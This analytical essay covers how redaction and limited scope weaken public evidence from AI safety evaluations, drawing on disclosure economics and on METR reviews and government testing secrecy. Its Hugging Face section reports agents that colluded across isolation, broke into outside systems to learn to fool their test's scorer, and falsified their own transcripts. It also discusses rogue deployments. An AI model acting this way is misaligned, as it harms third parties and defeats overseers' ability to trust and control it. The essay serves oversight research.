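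## What redaction and limited scope do to shared evidence

If METR and Apollo rechecked each other's findings, each would know what the other had left out of its published report. Ordinary readers don't know what was left out. A developer may have removed passages from the report and may have helped choose the questions it covers, so readers have to decide how to interpret the omissions.

### What silence tells a reader

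Economists studied a similar problem in the early 1980s. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently asked what buyers should think when a seller knows how good a product is and could prove it, but chooses not to.

Suppose AI models have safety scores spread evenly between 0 and 100. Each developer knows its own model's score and can publish it or stay silent, but can't falsify it. If nobody published, readers would guess that a typical model scores 50, so every developer with a higher score would gain by publishing. Only developers with scores below 50 would then stay silent. Readers would lower their guess for those developers to 25, and the ones with scores between 25 and 50 would want to publish too. This process, which economists call unraveling, continues until readers assume the worst of any developer that stays silent.

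Unraveling depends on readers knowing that the score exists and that the developer could have published it. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that it stops partway if some silence is innocent. Say that a fraction q of developers can't publish, perhaps because they never ran the test or because the result would reveal a trade secret, and that readers can't tell which developers these are. The others publish if their score is above some threshold t. A developer exactly at the threshold gains nothing either way, so t must equal the readers' guess about a silent developer:

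t = [q × 50 + (1 − q) × (t/100) × (t/2)] / [q + (1 − q) × (t/100)]

The first term in the numerator covers the innocent developers, whose average score is 50. The second covers those that are hiding a score below t, and their average is t/2. The solution is

t = 100 × √q / (1 + √q)

If 1% of developers have an innocent reason for silence, the threshold is about 9, and hardly any developers can hide a poor result by staying silent. If 25% have such a reason, the threshold rises to 33. A third of the developers that could publish then stay silent, and readers treat silent developers as only moderately worse than average.

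Real readers may be more trusting than this. In a laboratory experiment published in 2021, Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found that people were not suspicious enough of others who chose to withhold a number.

The same reasoning applies to redactions. Suppose that 10% of reports contain a damaging finding before redaction, and that developers always remove such findings. If they also remove harmless trade secrets from 5% of the other reports, a redacted report has a 69% chance of having contained a damaging finding. If they remove trade secrets from half of the others, the chance is 18%. If they remove something from every report, the chance is 10%, the same as if the reader had not known about the redaction. A developer with many real trade secrets can therefore hide a damaging finding more easily.

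A narrow scope can keep more information out of the shared evidence than redaction does, and readers are less likely to notice, because a question nobody investigated leaves no blacked-out passage.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face's systems. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behavior. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on August 26, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack, mainly to learn how to fool the software that scored their test.

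OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models were involved, and what were they for?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate?
7. Did the test itself contribute to the misbehavior?

The first six questions resemble ones METR had earlier proposed for any such incident. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was a reasonable question. Its answer somewhat favors the model, because an estimated 30 to 40% of the test's targets can't be broken in the intended way, which pushes agents toward cheating.

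METR and OpenAI postponed three questions from METR's earlier proposal: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behavior. They also excluded from the scope OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's investigation and repairs.

These exclusions matter because OpenAI has described events that no outsider checked in this investigation. In a talk at the Black Hat security conference, it said that agents had used unsanctioned message boards during training since May, and that they compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure after July 13, when the period under investigation ended. OpenAI also published its own report on the incident, partly based on METR's work. METR did not see that report before it was published, so METR's findings are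 not an endorsement of it.

### How the data affected the findings

The investigators originally had two days. OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a sample is useful for learning how the attackers reasoned, but it is a poor basis for estimating how many agents joined in because it probably includes too few of those that stayed out.

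The investigators described these limitations in their drafts, and OpenAI invited them back twice. On the third visit it supplied 1,196 transcripts, found with a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts. A participation rate from the first sample would have been very weak evidence, but the wider set let METR look at 533 agents that were already active on the board before the attack. METR reported that more than 90% of them joined it.

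This is some evidence that evaluators can get better data by writing down what is missing. OpenAI deserves credit for widening the selection, but it also had an incentive, since the public report would otherwise have described its data as incomplete.

The investigators then tested whether the wider set was complete. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and checked whether their transcripts included the agents that had written them. They estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although parts of many transcripts were missing. This is a good check because it compares two sets of records. If someone had removed an embarrassing transcript, that agent's messages would still have been on the board, and if someone had removed the messages too, other agents' replies might have revealed the removal. OpenAI supplied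 both sets, so the check can't exclude a careful and consistent deception, but METR noticed no sign of one.

The agents themselves had also falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, while looking for ways to mislead the scorer. All the cases METR found were small and obvious experiments, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones.

About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that the investigators could not query. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Transcripts show what the model did in July, but even with the same access to the model as OpenAI's staff, the investigators could not change the instructions or circumstances to see whether it would do it again. OpenAI also redacted some details of how it had trained and used the model, and the question about training was already outside the investigation's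 scope. As a result, the public has almost no outside evidence about why this model behaved as it did.

### Thirty excerpts and an AI analyst

The private version of the report quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property. METR paraphrased other passages, put the paraphrases in curly brackets, and marked places where it was unsure what the original meant.

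The limit affects claims about what the agents understood, but not the counts, which come from the full set of transcripts. METR reports that agents realized the attack was outside their task and unethical. To judge whether an agent realized this or only produced a sentence that sounded like it, a reader needs the exact words and some of what came before them. For most of the passages in the private report, the reader has at best METR's summary.

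The investigators couldn't read much of the material themselves because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even at 1 million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would take someone reading 250 words a minute more than 30 working years. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI.

Sol was also one of the models in the incident, accounting for about 5% of the agents. METR reports that the analyst agents missed a large amount of data in an early draft of a figure and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. One described a plainly malicious act without making clear that it was malicious. The analysts tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, so METR worried that they selected anecdotes that were too charitable to the agents or made their coordination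 look more impressive than it was. METR saw no case of Sol lying in its analysis, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed.

A second model from another developer could have reanalyzed a random sample of the transcripts. If both analyses had identified the same agents as joining the attack, readers could worry less about bias in Sol's analysis, though both models might still make the same kinds of mistake. But this would have required OpenAI to send its unredacted transcripts to a competitor's servers, or the investigators to run an open-weight model on OpenAI's computers.

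Some of the report's findings therefore deserve more trust than others. The board's records directly support the number of messages, and the investigators could check that number with ordinary software. The share of agents that joined the attack depends more on Sol's classifications, but 90% is so high that moderate errors would still leave a large majority. The estimate that at least 20% of agents were interested in tampering with their own records is much weaker, because looser criteria gave about 50%.

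### What a redaction statement adds

A redaction summary statement on the report's first page says that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted "no additional information that was important to our conclusions". Under the agreement, the investigators could always describe the general scope and terms of their work. OpenAI could remove anything else that was not already public, and the two sides tried to agree on wording describing what it had removed.

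Such a statement can help readers a great deal. Take the earlier example in which half of the harmless reports contain redactions, and a redacted report has an 18% chance of having lost a damaging finding. Suppose that a verifier who has seen the original gives a clean statement for 95% of the harmless reports, and wrongly gives one for 20% of the damaging ones. Among reports with a clean statement, the chance falls to about 4.5%:

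(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.45 × 0.95) ≈ 0.045

If the verifier lets half of the damaging redactions pass, the result is about 10%, which is where readers started.

METR admits that the fear of deterring developers from inviting outsiders affected the investigators' decisions during drafting, editing and redaction. The investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stand by their substantive claims, and nothing in the report suggests that they skewed any figures. But a reader can't know which close decisions favored OpenAI, so the report's mild tone is poor evidence that there was little to criticize.

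The wording "important to our conclusions" is also limited because the conclusions concern only the seven questions. If a passage about how OpenAI trained the model had no bearing on those questions, OpenAI could remove it and the statement would still be true, even if the passage was extremely important to the public.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions by the model itself that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR read both the redacted and unredacted versions of Anthropic's report, along with an unredacted internal critique by another Anthropic team and sample data from earlier tests.

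METR also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, for example that there was no known reason for the models' chains of thought to look misleadingly innocent. Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. (If training penalizes a model for writing down suspicious reasoning, the model may simply stop writing it down.) METR asked for details, which an outsider with only the published text would have had no reason to do. Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

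Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR considered what kind of material Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether it had balanced its interests fairly against the public's, and whether the missing material affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. The redactions were small, Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred, and METR found them justified. The only redactions METR singled out as significant covered some estimates of the computing power behind Opus 4 and some details of how the models differed. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic described in the public version what this information was about.

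Readers of the two documents therefore know roughly what is missing and where, and that an outsider who read the missing material agrees the risk was very low. That is considerably more than redaction alone would tell them. But they can't check this attested claim themselves, and METR couldn't directly verify the estimates of computing power either. METR had also hoped to interview employees separately about Anthropic's answers, but had completed only one interview by publication. Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication under a nondisclosure agreement, and the review led to no changes.

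Working with the developer in this way improves the developer's report but hides how bad the first draft was. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists 3 and 9, and Anthropic had dealt with many of the others in the meantime. A reader would learn more from the earlier list about how carefully Anthropic reasons when nobody is checking.

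METR handled this better in 2026, when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report. That part argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR published both its original review and an updated one, and recommended that readers use the original. It agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a survey of people using the model, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to show much about the overall risk. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". With only the report's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of other evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests.

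The criticism also helps readers judge the verifier's other reports. In the numerical example, the value of a clean statement depended on how often the verifier would let something bad pass. A verifier that publicly criticizes a developer's reasoning, even while accepting the conclusion, gives readers some evidence that it rarely lets bad things pass.

### A report that companies could leave silently

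METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, examines whether AI agents inside developers could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought, and to private information about how they used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their private information METR could publish. METR wrote the public report after that, and the companies had no right of approval over it.

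METR made large concessions to get this far. A company could withdraw at any time before approving its information, and METR would not disclose that it had. Companies could redact or anonymize their private information, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledges that some interesting supporting details were removed without any note. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

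Unraveling requires readers to know when a company has dropped out, and the right to leave silently prevents that. If a company had publicly joined and then dropped out, readers would have wondered what it had to hide. Under METR's terms, a fifth company could have started, seen a bad draft and left without readers hearing of it. The four that remained may therefore look better than the industry as a whole. But if exits had been public, some or all of the four might have refused to start, and readers would have learned nothing about them.

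METR concluded that agents in early 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not to make them hard to shut down. The first half of that conclusion is unwelcome to all four companies. METR's concessions all gave the companies ways to soften the report, so an unwelcome finding that still appeared in it deserves more weight. For the same reason, the lack of striking criticism of any one company deserves less weight, and readers can't use the report to decide which of the four is most careful.

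### Outside results in system cards

METR writes its own reports, but many results from outside evaluators reach the public through the developer's system card. The developer decides whether to include a result, how much space to give it, and which of the company's own results to put beside it.

Developers sometimes publish information that doesn't help them, such as Apollo's doubts about its own tests of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.6. But readers of a system card that names two outside evaluators can't tell whether the developer left out a third. Some developers have also had the right to approve evaluators' separate publications. METR describes its 2026 arrangements, which didn't include that right, as an improvement on its earlier ones.

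A simple remedy would be for each model's card to list every outside evaluator, with the dates of their tests, the version they tested and the access they had. Each evaluator would also write their own summary. Readers could then easily see whose results were missing.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a more detailed remedy for the tests themselves. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, and drew up a checklist for reporting tests of a model's knowledge of chemical and biological weapons. Among other things, a report should state:

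- what result would show that the model has, or lacks, the dangerous ability
- how many questions the test contained and who or what graded the answers
- exactly which version of the model took the test, and which safeguards were on
- how the testers tried to bring out its best performance
- how uncertain the scores are, and how people did on the same test
- what evidence would prove the report's conclusion wrong
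- how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements about them

Small details of this kind can change what a score means. McCaslin and colleagues mention that OpenAI changed a test of laboratory procedures from multiple choice to open-ended questions for its o3 report. This made the test harder and more realistic, but the score is not comparable with results from the original version.

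A checklist restores some of the pressure to disclose that is lost when developers have legitimate reasons for secrecy. A developer knows how many questions its test had, and can hardly claim that the number is a trade secret or a danger to the public. If the developer leaves it out, readers can reasonably suspect that it was embarrassingly low. They can't draw the same conclusion from a missing sample question about pathogens, because publishing one could be dangerous. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers show dangerous details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from it.

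STREAM covers how well a developer reports a test, so a bad test can get full marks. Its summary checklist also doesn't require developers to list every test they ran, so a company could describe its reassuring tests perfectly and leave out a worrying one.

### Government tests that stay secret

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department unit that tests models before their release, was the obvious body to write such statements in the United States. It used to publish some of its findings, but in June 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that White House officials had told it to stop while they put a new executive order into effect. The article, which the Hindustan Times reprinted as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relied on unnamed sources, who said that the center was still testing models internally. In November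 the center, by then renamed to include the words "Super Intelligence", was still not publishing its research and had no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*.

The order President Trump signed on June 2 set up a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking, and a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. The order did not require the framework to be secret, but Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported in August that only participating companies would receive its details.

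There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. A detailed report on how a model breaks into networks could teach attackers to do it, and publishing tests that draw on intelligence about unpatched software would be dangerous. Developers can't train on test questions they have never seen. A company may also tell the government more about a weakness if the government promises not to repeat it. The *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) shows that people who want more openness can accept much of this. In it, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research where possible, but he also praised the National Security Agency's expertise and warned about foreign theft of AI technology.

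The case for hiding the rules of the process is much weaker. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* accepts that some test details should be classified, but says there is no reason to conceal the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" (Fortune, 2026). Secrecy could also reduce participation, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, because firms that had not been briefed didn't know what they would be joining. In a letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*, five Democratic senators warned that foreign customers might turn to Chinese models if a "black-box" American process could cut off their access.

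Critics also worry about favoritism. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the administration has retaliated against AI companies before, and that people shouldn't have to trust it to treat those companies fairly. The nonprofit sued for the documents in September. On October 30 the government replied that it had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and would release none of them, even in part.

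The reply came with an index that describes each withheld record. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that one is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. The index resembles a redaction statement, with the advantage that a judge can read the originals and overrule the government. It proves that the framework exists and how long it is, but readers can infer very little about its contents. The government cites national security as one reason for withholding it, and readers can't tell whether that is the true reason or a convenient one.

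Outsiders can infer little from the release of a model that the government has tested. The executive order says that the framework is not a licensing requirement, so a developer can apparently release a model that did badly in testing. If the government had a known policy of announcing serious failures, its silence would be weak evidence that a model had none. Without such a policy, silence could mean that the model passed, that it failed or that the government never tested it.

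CAISI or a successor could publish a good deal without helping attackers, as UK AISI did when it published its Zero Energy results without explaining how to repeat the attack. The American institute could name the models it tested, give the dates and general criteria, and say whether each model had crossed a threshold. Until it does something like this, American developers that want a government institute to vouch for the dangerous details in their reports will have to ask a foreign one.
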